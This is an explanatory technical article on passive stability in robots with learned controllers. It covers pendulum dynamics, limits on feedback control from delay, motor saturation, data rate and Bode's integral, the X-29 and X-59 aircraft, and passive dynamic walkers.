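# Passive stability in AI-controlled robots: how bodies and surroundings limit the effects of controller errors

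## What does it mean for a machine to be stable without correction?

Passive stability is the tendency of a physical system to reduce a disturbance by mechanics alone, without sensing it. If someone knocks a hanging lamp, it swings for a while and then hangs straight again. A keeled boat comes upright after a gust in the same way. Other machines work only with constant correction. Åström and Murray note in their textbook on feedback that the Wright Flyer was unstable, so its pilot had to correct it continuously.

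The difference matters for robots that run on learned controllers, such as neural networks that turn camera images into movements, because these controllers sometimes issue wrong commands. The effect of a wrong command depends partly on the robot's body, so the same error can fade in one robot, persist in another and grow in a third.

### A pendulum hanging and a pendulum upright

Control engineers divide such a system into a plant and a controller. The plant (Åström and Murray call it the process) is the physical system under control, including the machine's body and the surroundings it acts on. The controller turns observations into commands, and is usually called a policy when it comes from machine learning. The system runs in closed loop if the commands depend on sensor readings, and in open loop if they don't.

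The simplest plant that shows the main ideas is a rigid rod with a weight at one end and a pivot at the other. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, his course notes at MIT, writes its motion as

$$ml^2\ddot\theta + b\dot\theta + mgl\sin\theta = u$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from hanging straight down, $m$ the mass, $l$ the length of the rod, $g$ the acceleration of gravity, $b$ the friction and $u$ the torque of a motor at the pivot. With the motor off, the rod can stay still in two positions, hanging and upright. A perturbation is any departure from the intended motion, whether it comes from a push or from a wrong command. Near the hanging position gravity pulls the weight back and friction drains the swing, so the perturbation dies out. Near the upright position gravity pulls the weight further away.

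While a perturbation $e$ is small, it changes roughly as $e(t) = e(0)\,e^{pt}$, where $p$ is its growth rate. The perturbation shrinks if $p$ is negative and grows if $p$ is positive. For an upright rod one metre long, with its mass at the tip and no friction, $p$ is about 3.1 per second. If the rod starts at rest with a lean of one degree, it leans by about eleven degrees a second later.

In the neutral case, $p = 0$, an error neither shrinks nor grows. For example, a hanging pendulum without friction keeps swinging forever to whatever height the push gave it. Åström and Murray count this as a weak form of stability, since the motion stays near the intended one, and reserve "asymptotically stable" for motions that also converge to it. The distinction matters in practice for controller errors, so it helps to use "stable" only when errors shrink.

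A system recovers from a perturbation only if it remains in its basin of attraction, the set of states from which it returns to its intended motion. Tedrake shows that with heavy friction, the hanging pendulum returns from any angle except exactly upright. The unpowered upright pendulum has no basin. A controller can create one, but the motor's maximum torque limits its size. If that maximum is a fifth of $mgl$, the torque that gravity exerts when the rod is horizontal, a rod that starts at rest more than about 11.5 degrees from upright falls even with the motor pushing back at full strength.

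Some machines are meant to keep moving, so they are stable if they return to a repeating motion after a disturbance. A repeating motion that nearby motions converge to is called a stable limit cycle. A clock's pendulum has one, maintained by a small push from the clockwork on each swing. A swing that is too wide loses more energy to friction than the push supplies, and one that is too narrow loses less, so the pendulum gradually returns to its usual width of swing. After a jolt, the pendulum's swing recovers but its timing does not, so the clock keeps showing a slightly wrong time.

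### Why friction is not enough

A cart with drag can keep an error in position, much as the clock keeps its lost seconds. Suppose a 10 kg cart on a level floor has a drag of 20 newtons for each metre per second of speed, and a brief wrong command leaves it rolling 0.5 metres per second too fast. Drag removes this speed error quickly ($p$ is −2 per second), and less than 2% of it remains after two seconds. By then the cart is about 25 centimetres ahead of where it should be, and no force returns it to the right position, so it is stable in speed but neutral in position.

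If the wrong command persists, drag limits the cart's speed error but not its position error. A steady excess force of 10 newtons holds the speed error at 0.5 metres per second, so the position error grows by half a metre every second for as long as the force lasts.

Damping (friction, drag, anything that opposes motion) and restoring force (gravity on a hanging weight, a spring, anything that points back to the intended position) therefore do different jobs. A spring between the cart and a post would bring it back, but without drag the cart would oscillate about its proper place indefinitely. It needs both. Nor does damping rescue a system whose forces point the wrong way. Åström and Murray simplify the upright pendulum near its balance point to $\ddot\theta = \theta - \gamma\dot\theta$, where $\theta$ is now the lean from upright and $\gamma$ measures friction. The growth rate that follows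 is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-\gamma + \sqrt{\gamma^2 + 4}\right)$$

which equals 1 without friction, 0.41 for $\gamma = 2$ and about 0.10 for $\gamma = 10$. (The unit of time here is the pendulum's own, about a third of a second for the one-metre rod.) No amount of friction brings $p$ to zero. An upright pendulum in syrup still falls, only slowly.

Even a stable plant tolerates a lasting wrong command only up to a certain size. A constant motor torque of half $mgl$ shifts the hanging pendulum's resting position by 30 degrees, but the pendulum still settles there. Tedrake points out that above $mgl$ the pendulum has no resting position and turns forever.

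### Machines that people call passive

Writers on robots use the word "passive" for machines that have little in common. In the strict sense, a passive machine is one without power. Examples are a hanging pendulum and the passive dynamic walker, a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a slope without motors or sensors. *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2018) describes such cases as self-stabilisation by a "mechanical feedback loop", in which the body's contact with the ground produces the correction that a controller would otherwise supply. The paper adds that this description is idealised, since "stability" is harder to define for a machine whose feet strike the ground than for a pendulum.

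Errors can also die out in a powered machine that runs a fixed series of commands, a property called open-loop stability. An upright pendulum is one example. If a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough, the rod stays upright, and it falls when the motor stops. Andrew Stephenson described the effect in 1908 and Pyotr Kapitza explained it in 1951. For small, rapid shaking, the pivot's top speed must exceed $\sqrt{2gl}$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $l$ is the pendulum's length. A 20-centimetre rod whose pivot moves one centimetre either way needs about 32 shakes a second. With a little friction, the rod returns to upright after a small push, even though no sensor measures its tilt and the motor's commands never change.

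The third use of the word is the most likely to mislead. When a humanoid robot stands still while its AI policy works out what to do next, a faster controller beneath the policy keeps it upright by measuring and correcting the joints many times a second, even though the body seems to stay up by itself. If these lower loops are counted as part of the plant the policy controls, that plant may well be open-loop stable, meaning that the robot stays on its feet while the policy repeats one command. But this stability depends on sensors, software and power. Feedback also brings its own problems, including oscillation, runaway behaviour and sensor noise, as Åström and Murray note.

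Passivity means that a system cannot give out more energy than it has stored or received, which is a different property from passive stability. *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* (2021) gives the formal version, which requires a non-negative function $V$ of the system's state that rises no faster than the power coming in. Without friction, Tedrake's pendulum gains energy at exactly the rate $u\dot\theta$, motor torque times angular velocity, and friction can only lower that rate. The pendulum therefore has passivity at every angle, including upright, but it can still fall from upright when unpowered without violating the energy condition. With one kilogram on a one-metre rod, it converts about 20 joules of stored energy into motion and passes through the bottom at more than 6 metres per second.

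Whether a machine stands or falls depends on where its stored energy is lowest. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) explains that passivity merely restates the conservation of energy for a machine without a controller, but for a controlled machine it implies, under weak conditions, stability at the minimum of the stored energy. A designer who wants the machine to settle somewhere else has to move that minimum, which can be difficult. *Passivity-Based Nonlinear Control* (2026) works through a case in which the energy needs reshaping along a coordinate that no motor drives.

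Roboticists value passivity mainly for robots that touch things. Two passive systems joined in feedback form another passive system, but if a robot is not passive, there is some passive environment that would cause unbounded motion when coupled to it. Passivity does not, however, ensure that a robot arm will stay where it is.

### The layers of a robot's control

Present-day robots arrange their controllers in layers, with the slower ones on top. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's own account of a humanoid that loads a dishwasher, describes three layers. The top layer interprets the scene and the spoken task, the middle layer turns sensor readings into target joint positions, and the lowest, a neural network trained on human movement, handles balance and contact. The account gives no rate for the top layer, but Figure's *Helix* reports that it ran at 7 to 9 updates a second (hertz,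 Hz) in the previous version.

Research robots follow the same order with different numbers. *HALO* (2026) has a humanoid work with a person, and *DemoHLM* (2025) teaches one to handle objects while it walks. *WB-WAM* (2026) combines whole-body motion with dexterous hands. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) is about a whole-body control policy, and *ENPIRE* (2026) is about a fleet of robot arms that practise unattended.

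| System | Policy | Faster layers beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure, Helix 02 | 200 Hz | balance controller, 1,000 Hz |
| *HALO* | 2 Hz | whole-body controller, 50 Hz |
| *DemoHLM* | 10 Hz | whole-body controller, 50 Hz |
| *WB-WAM* | 20 Hz | tracking policy, 50 Hz; motor commands, 500 Hz |
| *ENPIRE* | 30 Hz | joint controllers, 100 Hz |
| *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control* | 50 Hz | motor interface, 500 Hz |

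The joint loops often do electronically what the spring and the drag did for the cart. In *TWIST2* (2025), a learned controller sets target joint positions 50 times a second, and a proportional-derivative (PD) loop converts them into torque. The PD loop pushes each joint toward its target in proportion to the distance, like a spring, and opposes its speed, like a damper. The mechanics beneath all the loops (mass, friction, the flexibility of the structure, and the ground) have no update rate, because physical forces act continuously.

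These layers let the upper ones run for half a second or more without responding to new sensor data. The policy in *HALO* sends a command and holds it constant for 500 milliseconds while the controller beneath it keeps the robot balanced. That is a long time for an unstable body, since the tilt of the one-metre upright rod grows two and a half times in half a second. *WB-WAM* plans 32 steps of movement at once and carries out 20 of them before it plans again from a new camera image, so its top layer runs in open loop for a full second. The tracking policy still controls the body and legs during that time, but the commands for the hands bypass part of that stack and go straight to the joints.

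However, a robot can keep its joints steady and still fail its task. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds in 97.5% of trials on a set of table-top tasks when its training matches the refresh rate of its slow layer. The same policy succeeds in only 61.4% when it is trained without the delay between refreshes and then run with a refresh every two seconds. This is partly because the stored description of the scene includes the robot's own position, which is wrong as soon as the arm moves. A table-top arm stays upright when its commands are out of date, but it still follows them, and its spring-like loop pulls it toward a wrong target as firmly as toward a right one.

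If Hoffmann and Patni (2025) are right, the mechanics contribute little in such robots. In *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, they argue that robots built around large AI models mostly have simple bodies, and that the commands, such as a gripper position plus "open" or "close", leave little room to exploit what the body could do. The systems they discuss date from 2022 to 2024, and newer humanoids have far more complex bodies. But Figure still attributes balance to a network running a thousand times a second, which means the stability comes from fast correction. Others say that a well-shaped body takes over computation from the controller, and call this "morphological computation", a label that Hoffmann and Patni reject.

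### Four kinds of protection

When people say that a robot's body makes it safe against a bad command, they may have any of four things in mind.

The body may shrink the error, but only if the error's growth rate is negative and the machine is inside the basin of attraction. Even then, this works only for quantities that something restores, such as the cart's speed but not its position.

The body can also slow the growth of an error without stopping it, as syrup slows the fall of an upright pendulum. The extra time helps only if a person or another controller notices the fault and can act on it.

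Limiting harm is different again, because it concerns the worst outcome any command could cause, not the return to the intended motion. Weak motors, low weight and energy limits all help, but a limit on torque does not by itself limit height or speed. In Tedrake's pendulum, a motor weaker than $mgl$ cannot lift the weight straight to the top, but it can get it there by pushing in time with the swing to add energy, unless friction is too strong. Conversely, a hanging pendulum with a very heavy bob reliably reduces its errors but can still break someone's leg as it swings.

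Finally, a machine may be able to come to rest in a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without power or control and without causing harm. The hanging pendulum is already in one. The cart rolls to a stop when its motor loses power, and whether that is safe depends on where it stops. In *ENPIRE*, force limits make a bad contact end in what the paper calls a "safe stall" instead of a push that damages the hardware, which matters because nobody is standing by to intervene. The limits cap the harm and stop the motion, but the power stays on. The arms use their motors to hold themselves up against gravity, so a stall with power is little evidence of what they would do without it.

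## Why is an unstable machine less tolerant of controller errors?

On an unstable plant an error keeps growing after the wrong command that caused it has ended. At growth rate $p$ it doubles every $\ln 2/p$ seconds. For an upright rod with its weight at the tip, $p = \sqrt{g/l}$. Once a one-metre rod is falling, its error doubles about every 0.22 seconds. For a 25-centimetre rod the figure is 0.11 seconds. (From rest the first doubling takes about twice as long, because the rod has to pick up speed.)

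This is why a long stick is easier to balance on the palm than a short one. Leong and Doyle (2016) remark in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* that this seems backwards, since tall objects usually topple more easily than short ones.

Feedback can hold the rod up, but delay, motor strength, information and a conservation law each limit how well. These limits apply even to the best possible controller, so they show how much margin for error a worse one has.

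### Delay

A controller always acts on slightly old information. If $\tau$ seconds pass between a measurement and the response to it, an error grows by a factor of $e^{p\tau}$ before any correction reaches it. Leong and Doyle prove that the whole feedback loop inherits this factor. Let $T$ be the ratio between the movement of the stick and the sensor error that causes it, at each frequency. Then, whatever the controller,

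$$\max_\omega |T(j\omega)| \ge e^{p\tau}$$

The proof starts from the fact that a loop can stabilise the rod only if $T$, extended to complex frequencies, equals 1 at the point $p$. The delay contributes a factor of $e^{-p\tau}$ there, so the rest of $T$ must contribute at least $e^{p\tau}$. Because the rest of $T$ is stable, its peak over real frequencies is at least as large as its size at $p$. At real frequencies the delay changes only the timing of a signal, so the peak of $T$ is also at least $e^{p\tau}$.

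For the one-metre rod and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit is about 1.9, so at the worst frequency a one-centimetre error in the measured position moves the rod by at least 1.9 centimetres. With a delay of half a second, the limit rises to 4.8. This is one reason humanoids use control loops that run hundreds of times a second to balance.

The choice of sensor can make this worse. If a person watches a point below the weight, the stick can swing while that point stays still, which raises the least possible amplification. By Leong and Doyle's formula, watching the midpoint of a light one-metre stick multiplies it by about 5.8.

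Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, tested whether learned controllers run into the same limit. In simulation, they trained a policy by trial and error to balance a one-metre pole on a cart for ten seconds, and varied how much of the pole the camera could see. With the whole pole in view, the policy succeeded in every trial when it received exact positions, but in 58% of trials when a neural network estimated the position from colour images, with a typical error of 0.25% of the range. With the top tenth of the pole hidden, the success rate fell to 1% with colour images but stayed at 100% with exact positions.

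With the top 30% hidden, the policy failed after less than two seconds on average, even with exact positions. Since there was no sensor noise, amplified noise cannot explain the failure. Xu and colleagues suspect that training itself becomes harder when only a nearly perfect policy earns a useful reward. Their conventionally designed controllers got worse in the same order. They also point out that comparable bounds exist for nonlinear controllers, so such limits also apply to neural networks.

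### Motor strength

Every motor has a maximum force, and beyond some error the plant's own push exceeds it. In the simplest model,

$$\dot x = px + u, \qquad |u| \le U$$

where $x$ is the error, $u$ the command and $U$ the motor's limit. If $x$ is larger than $U/p$, then $px$ is larger than $U$, and the error goes on growing even with the motor pushing back at full strength. No controller recovers from there.

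For the pendulum, the $x$ in this equation is $\theta + \dot\theta/p$, which combines the lean with the speed of falling. For a rod at rest and a motor limited to a fifth of $mgl$, the largest recoverable lean is the same 11.5 degrees as before. But the same motor also can't bring back a one-metre rod that passes through exactly upright at 36 degrees a second.

A stronger motor moves the boundary out, but it also makes wrong commands stronger. Suppose the rod is perfectly balanced and the controller commands full force in the wrong direction. The error is then

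$$x(t) = \frac{U}{p}\left(e^{pt} - 1\right)$$

which reaches $U/p$ when $e^{pt} = 2$, exactly one doubling time later. In this model a full-strength wrong command puts the one-metre rod beyond rescue in 0.22 seconds, however strong the motor is. With the weak motor above, the rod leans by less than three degrees at that moment and looks nearly upright.

Responding to sensor noise also uses up motor strength. In *Performance limitations for unstable SISO plants*, Havre and Skogestad show that for the plant above, if the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, the worst-case noise makes any linear controller issue commands at least $2p$ times as large as the noise. With $p = 10$ and a motor limit of 1, the loop can therefore tolerate noise of at most 0.05. When they simulated noise one percent above that figure, the motor hit its limit and the system became unstable. Their theory covers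 only linear systems, so the simulation supports the link between the bound and the loss of stability but doesn't prove it in general.

### Information

The controller also has to learn enough about the plant to correct it. During each doubling time the range of states the rod might be in doubles, and one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) can halve it again. So stabilisation takes at least one bit per doubling time. As a data rate $R$ in bits per second, this is

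$$R > \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_i p_i$$

where the sum runs over the plant's unstable growth rates. For the one-metre rod the minimum is about 4.5 bits per second.

Control theorists call this the data-rate theorem and usually write it for systems that move in steps. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the minimum data rate for noise-free linear systems as the sum of the logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues, which are the factors by which errors grow in one step. If a controller samples the rod ten times a second, an error grows by a factor of 1.37 per step. The base-2 logarithm of 1.37 is 0.45, so the controller needs at least 0.45 bits per step, which is the same 4.5 bits per second.

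*Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) notes that the critical data rate, the minimum needed to stabilize a system, depends only on the product of the system's unstable eigenvalues. A machine with a hundred joints that settle by themselves therefore needs no information to stay stable, though it needs plenty to do useful work.

The rate is also a minimum for ideal conditions, and *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) points out that disturbances and slow communication can't lower it. A camera delivers millions of bits a second, so the limit seldom matters by itself, and timing matters more. If a controller measured the angle of the one-metre rod only every two seconds, an error of a hundredth of a degree at one measurement would grow to about five degrees by the next.

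### Bode's integral

The last limit concerns a trade-off that no controller can avoid. Engineers describe feedback by its sensitivity $S$, which compares the effect of a disturbance with feedback to its effect without. Where $|S|$ is below 1 the feedback helps, and where it is above 1 the feedback makes matters worse. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, found in the 1940s that the logarithm of $|S|$, added up over all frequencies, is zero for a stable loop. The version for unstable plants is

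$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi\sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i)$$

The sum covers every unstable growth rate in the plant and the controller. The formula holds for a linear loop with one input and one output if the closed loop is stable and the open-loop response falls off faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies. For the one-metre rod, the right-hand side is about 9.8, so amplification exceeds reduction by that amount under every controller that keeps the rod up.

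In his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Gunter Stein compared a control designer to a ditch digger. Improving the response at some frequencies makes it worse at others, just as dirt dug from a ditch has to go somewhere else. An unstable machine starts with extra dirt to place, before the designer has improved the response at any frequency.

One might hope to spread the heap so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that nobody notices it. In the printed version, Stein (2003) answers that real hardware behaves as designed only up to some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, $\Omega_a$. All the dirt has to fit below it. Even if the controller spreads it perfectly evenly, the sensitivity there is $e^{\pi p/\Omega_a}$. Stein puts a human's available bandwidth at about 2 Hz. For someone balancing the one-metre rod this gives a sensitivity of 2.2, and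 shortening the rod makes every one of these figures worse:

| | 1 m rod | 0.25 m rod |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 3.1 per second | 6.3 per second |
| Doubling time | 0.22 s | 0.11 s |
| Least peak amplification of sensor error, 0.2 s delay | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Least data rate | 4.5 bits/s | 9.0 bits/s |
| Bode's integral | 9.8 | 19.7 |
| Even sensitivity, 2 Hz bandwidth | 2.2 | 4.8 |

### The X-29

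Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings. An aircraft is unstable in pitch if its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity, because when the nose rises, lift increases and pushes it up further. The X-29's designers wanted a little of this instability at supersonic speed. But the point where lift acts moves forward when an aircraft slows below the speed of sound, and at those lower speeds the X-29's growth rate reached 6 per second, which would have made flying it by hand like balancing a stick one foot long.

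Stein estimated the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and assumed that the pilot needed good control up to $\Omega_1 = 3$ radians per second. Bode's integral then sets the lowest possible peak sensitivity:

$$M_s = \exp\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right) \approx 1.75$$

The X-29 was too unstable to meet the usual military standard, which requires a phase margin of 45 degrees. Phase margin measures how much extra lag a control loop can take before its corrections start to feed an oscillation. Stein's idealised design reached 35 degrees. Several teams had used advanced design software to search for an acceptable controller, and argued about why they couldn't find one, before they accepted that none existed. The X-29 flew under a relaxed specification.

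*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer's study for NASA, re-examines flight models that include the X-29. In the X-29's slow landing configuration, with a growth rate of 1.5 per second, the phase margin works out at about 195 milliseconds, which is how much extra delay a faulty controller could add before the aircraft became unstable. At Mach 0.9 and low altitude, with a growth rate of 5.1 per second, the margin is about 43 milliseconds. Part of the difference comes from how engineers tuned the two control loops.

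An unstable machine can go out of control if its controller's corrections are too weak, as well as if they are too strong. At Mach 0.9, the control loop became unstable if its corrections grew to 1.8 times their intended strength or shrank to less than half of it. On a stable machine, the corrections can fade to nothing without causing a runaway.

Stein's rule of thumb for designers is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate of the instability. For the X-29, the ratio was less than seven. A designer can meet the rule with faster hardware or a less unstable body, but not with better software alone.

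He also stressed that such a controller has to keep working. The X-29 had three digital control channels, with voting to reject a faulty output, and three simpler analog channels as backup. Duplication protects against random failures, but identical channels share any design mistake, so they all issue the same wrong command and voting doesn't reject it. The backup channels therefore used different hardware and control laws.

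### Stein's accidents

Motors are limited in speed as well as force. An aircraft's control surfaces lag behind when the controller commands them to move faster than they can. In Stein's simulations of the X-29, small pilot commands gave a bouncy but stable response. Larger commands made the surfaces move at their maximum rate, and beyond that point a very small increase sent the aircraft out of control.

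Stein linked this to the Saab Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, and investigators attributed the accident to oscillations involving saturated controls. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. Another redesign succeeded, and Saab had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996.

Stein's most serious example was the Chernobyl reactor. At low power, more steam in the reactor's cooling tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. From the final rise in power, Stein estimated a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, similar to that of a ten-foot broomstick balanced upright. Operators had let the power fall into the unstable range and had switched off automatic shutdown circuits. When the reaction accelerated, the control rods moved in too slowly to stop it, even at their maximum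 speed.

Stein relied on seminar notes from 1986 and warned that the simplified reading was his own. Later investigators gave more weight to the rods, which at first strengthened the reaction as they entered the core. On their account, speed was only part of the problem, because the emergency command briefly had the wrong effect. Stein chose these accidents to make a point, and they illustrate how instability and saturated controls combine, but they don't show how often instability causes accidents.

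### The X-59

NASA returned to Stein's calculation when it had a similar difficulty with the X-59, a long, thin aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin built to fly supersonically without a loud boom. The X-59's worst growth rate is about 3.1 per second, roughly half the X-29's and about the same as the one-metre rod's. Grauer still found the task of controlling it "not significantly easier", because its structure begins to flex at around 33 radians per second, about half the frequency at which the X-29's does, which leaves the controller less bandwidth.

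Grauer also corrected Stein. The figure of 40 radians per second for the X-29 was about right, but it came mainly from the actuators that move the control surfaces, in combination with the control law, rather than from the fuselage or the computer, as Stein had thought. A filter that anticipates changes had raised the usable bandwidth from about 25 to 40, so available bandwidth depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had treated it as fixed by the hardware. Bode's integral still held for three versions of one X-29 control loop with different peaks. The computed total was the same for all three and matched the formula to every decimal place that Grauer printed.

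This weakens the calculation as a design tool. Grauer concluded that it gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set limits for a particular aircraft, and that detailed simulation is still better for that. Stein's formula was too optimistic when applied to the X-59 with a bandwidth estimated from the hardware. The usual guaranteed bounds then looked too pessimistic, because the margins Grauer measured directly in the models were adequate. However, NASA had first set lower requirements for the X-59 than the general military ones.

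The flights so far are consistent with that judgement. The X-59 first flew in October 2025 and had reached Mach 0.95 by late May (NASA, 2026). It broke the sound barrier on 5 June (Hatfield, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, 2026). A week later it flew at its intended Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026).

### Why designers accept instability

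Engineers make some aircraft unstable on purpose. In a stable aircraft, the tail has to push down to balance the lift, which cancels some of that lift, and the aircraft also has to carry the tail's weight. Reducing stability lets the tail be lighter and push down less, and it makes the aircraft quicker to respond and more manoeuvrable. Aeronautical engineers call this design approach relaxed stability.

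Good feedback can keep an unstable machine under control. Stein reports that the X-29 aircraft completed 374 test flights without incident, even though it fell short of the normal stability margins. Its engineers, however, knew how fast the instability grew, measured the margins in flight and built a simple, well-understood controller with independent backups. A robot with a learned policy and the same growth rate would have the same narrow margins, and its builders would find it harder to show that the policy stays within them.

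Airliner makers have been more cautious. The Airbus A320 relies on computers to carry the pilot's commands to its main control surfaces, but the aircraft itself is not unstable in pitch. Stein notes that if the electronic connections fail, it can keep cruising and the crew can bring it down with a mechanical backup, although a complete failure just before touchdown could be catastrophic.

### Stable plants under bad control

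A controller can still endanger a stable plant. For a stable loop, Bode's integral is zero, so feedback that reduces disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them at others. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, in *What's New is What's Old*, give an example from spacecraft, which turn by changing the speed of heavy wheels inside them. The wheel and its controller form a stable loop, and raising the controller's gain makes it better at cancelling slow disturbances such as friction. But as the bandwidth setting rose from 50% to 150% of the nominal design, the peak sensitivity rose from 1.34 to 3.29, which is worse than Stein's estimate for the X-29.

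A controller can also make a stable plant unstable. In the plant $\dot x = -x + u$, an error dies out if the controller does nothing. If someone wires a sensor backwards, so that the controller sends $u = 2x$ instead of $u = -2x$, the equation becomes $\dot x = x$ and the error grows. Switching the controller off makes the error die out again. With an upright rod, the same wiring fault makes the rod fall faster, and switching the controller off only slows the fall to its uncontrolled rate.

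## How can a legged machine keep its gait without sensing?

Toys that waddle down a ramp without motors or sensors go back to at least 1888. They might be expected to fall within a step or two, because each leg in turn acts as an upright pendulum that pivots at the foot, as in human walking, and an upright pendulum needs constant correction. In the 1980s the aeronautical engineer Tad McGeer worked out why they stay up.

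*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a machine with stiff legs half a metre long. It had a centre leg and a pair of outer legs that swung together, so it couldn't tip sideways. Someone started it by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady walk. Because the legs had no knees, small motors lifted the feet clear of the ramp, but gravity and inertia alone produced the gait.

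### One step down a ramp

During a step, the machine pivots over its standing foot while the other leg swings forward like a hanging pendulum. This swing largely determines how long the step takes, which is about 0.63 seconds in McGeer's machine.

Then the front foot hits the ramp and the rear foot lifts off. Before that, the hip was moving forward and down in a circle around the rear foot. Now it has to move forward and up in a circle around the front foot, and the impact removes the part of its velocity that points along the front leg. If all the mass is at the hip, the feet are points and the angle between the legs is $2\alpha$, the impact multiplies the hip's speed by $\cos 2\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ radians, which McGeer gives as typical of human walking, such a machine keeps 83% of its speed and 68% of its kinetic energy.

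The slope replaces the lost energy. McGeer's machine took this stride on a slope of 2.5%, where each 30-centimetre step lowered it by about 7 millimetres.

The impact takes a share of the energy, whereas the slope supplies a fixed amount, and this difference regulates the speed. A machine that walks too fast loses more at each impact than it gains from the slope, so it slows down, and one that walks too slowly speeds up. McGeer shows this with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls on its spokes. Let $E_k$ be the wheel's kinetic energy just after the $k$-th spoke lands, $G$ the energy it gains from the slope in each step, and $\eta$ the fraction of its speed that survives an impact. Then

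$$E_{k+1} = \eta^2\,(E_k + G)$$

At the steady speed the energy has a value $E^*$ that repeats from step to step. Subtracting it from both sides gives

$$E_{k+1} - E^* = \eta^2\,(E_k - E^*)$$

For a wheel with its mass at the hub and the stride above, $\eta^2$ is 0.68, so each step removes about a third of any error in energy.

Each step of the wheel ends at a fixed angle, when the next spoke lands, rather than at a fixed time, so a wheel that tips forward too fast lands sooner. This helps explain why the wheel is stable even though the lean of an upright half-metre rod with its weight at the tip grows about sixteenfold in 0.63 seconds.

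A walker is much easier to upset than a wheel because it has to bring its other leg forward in time, whereas a wheel always has another spoke in place.

### The step-to-step map

To find out whether a walker is stable, McGeer compared its state at the start of one step with its state at the start of the next. Three numbers describe that state: the angle of the legs, the speed of the leg that bears the weight, and the speed of the leg about to swing. For small errors, the rule that connects one step to the next (the step-to-step map) is

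$$e_{k+1} = S\,e_k$$

where $e_k$ lists the three errors at the start of step $k$ and $S$ is a three-by-three matrix. Certain combinations of errors keep their proportions from step to step, and each step only multiplies them by a fixed number. These numbers, the eigenvalues of $S$, are the gait's multipliers. A multiplier of 0.6 turns an error of 5 degrees into 3 degrees after one step and about 0.4 degrees after five. A negative multiplier also reverses the error's direction at each step. The gait is stable if every multiplier is smaller than 1 in size.

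McGeer calculated multipliers of 0.70, −0.05 and −0.83 for his machine. The first applies mainly to errors in walking speed, which fade as the energy lost at impact and the energy gained from the slope return to balance. The second applies to errors in the motion of the swinging leg, which almost vanish at the next impact. The third applies to a mismatch between step length and speed. Steps then alternate between too long and too short, and the error takes between three and four steps to halve, a growth rate of about −0.3 per second.

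A legged machine can keep its gait without sensing only if its design is right. Friction helps a hanging pendulum settle, but McGeer found that even a little friction at the hip can make the walking cycle disappear, so he fitted ball bearings there. Shifting the legs' centre of mass forward or back by a few millimetres noticeably changed how it felt to start the machine by hand.

### Why a stable gait can be fragile

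Mariano Garcia and colleagues later reduced McGeer's walker to what they called the simplest walking model. It has two rigid legs, a frictionless hip, and feet so light that the swinging leg doesn't disturb the standing one. The only number that can vary is the slope. Obayashi, Aoi and colleagues (2014) report in *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking* that the model has a stable gait on slopes of up to 0.015 radians, or about 0.9 degrees. On steeper slopes it starts to limp, repeating its pattern every two steps, then every four. The gait then becomes chaotic, which means the model keeps walking but never quite repeats itself. Above 0.019 radians, or 1.1 degrees, it has no lasting gait.

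Obayashi and colleagues also mapped the model's basin of attraction at the start of a step, measuring the standing leg's angle in radians and its speed in units of $\sqrt{g/l}$. On a slope of 0.011, the sum of angle and speed varies by no more than about 0.05 across the basin, while their difference varies by about 0.7. For a model with one-metre legs, the workable starting speeds at a given leg angle therefore span at most about 9 degrees per second. The true range is narrower because the basin is V-shaped and has slits in it, and the model falls if it starts in one of them.

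The basin of attraction is thin because the standing leg acts as an inverted pendulum. Errors grow as the leg passes over the top, so the usable landings come from a much smaller range of starting states. At one edge of the region from which the model can take at least one step, the leg barely reaches upright, and with slightly less speed it would fall back.

A multiplier describes only what happens to very small errors, and it does not show how small they must be. Suppose that an error of $e$ degrees becomes $0.6e + ce^2$ after one step. The multiplier is 0.6 whatever the value of $c$. With $c = 0.05$, positive errors below 8 degrees shrink toward zero, but with $c = 0.4$, only those below 1 degree do, and an error of 5 degrees grows to 13 degrees after one step.

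In the simplest walking model, too, the basin's shape hardly changes as the slope increases and the gait goes from steady to limping to chaotic, even though the multipliers change a lot. Wisse, Schwab and colleagues (2005) likewise found in *How to Keep From Falling Forward* that the model is stable but can handle only very small disturbances.

McGeer calculated that his walkers could tolerate a starting speed for the swinging leg anywhere from below zero (swinging backwards) to more than one and a half times its usual value, but that many tolerated an error of only a few percent in the speed of the standing leg. He also calculated that a typical walker would survive a mid-stride push at the hip about a quarter as strong as the push needed to topple a similar machine standing still with its legs locked apart. Among stronger pushes, the walker survived some that were harder than others that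 made it fall.

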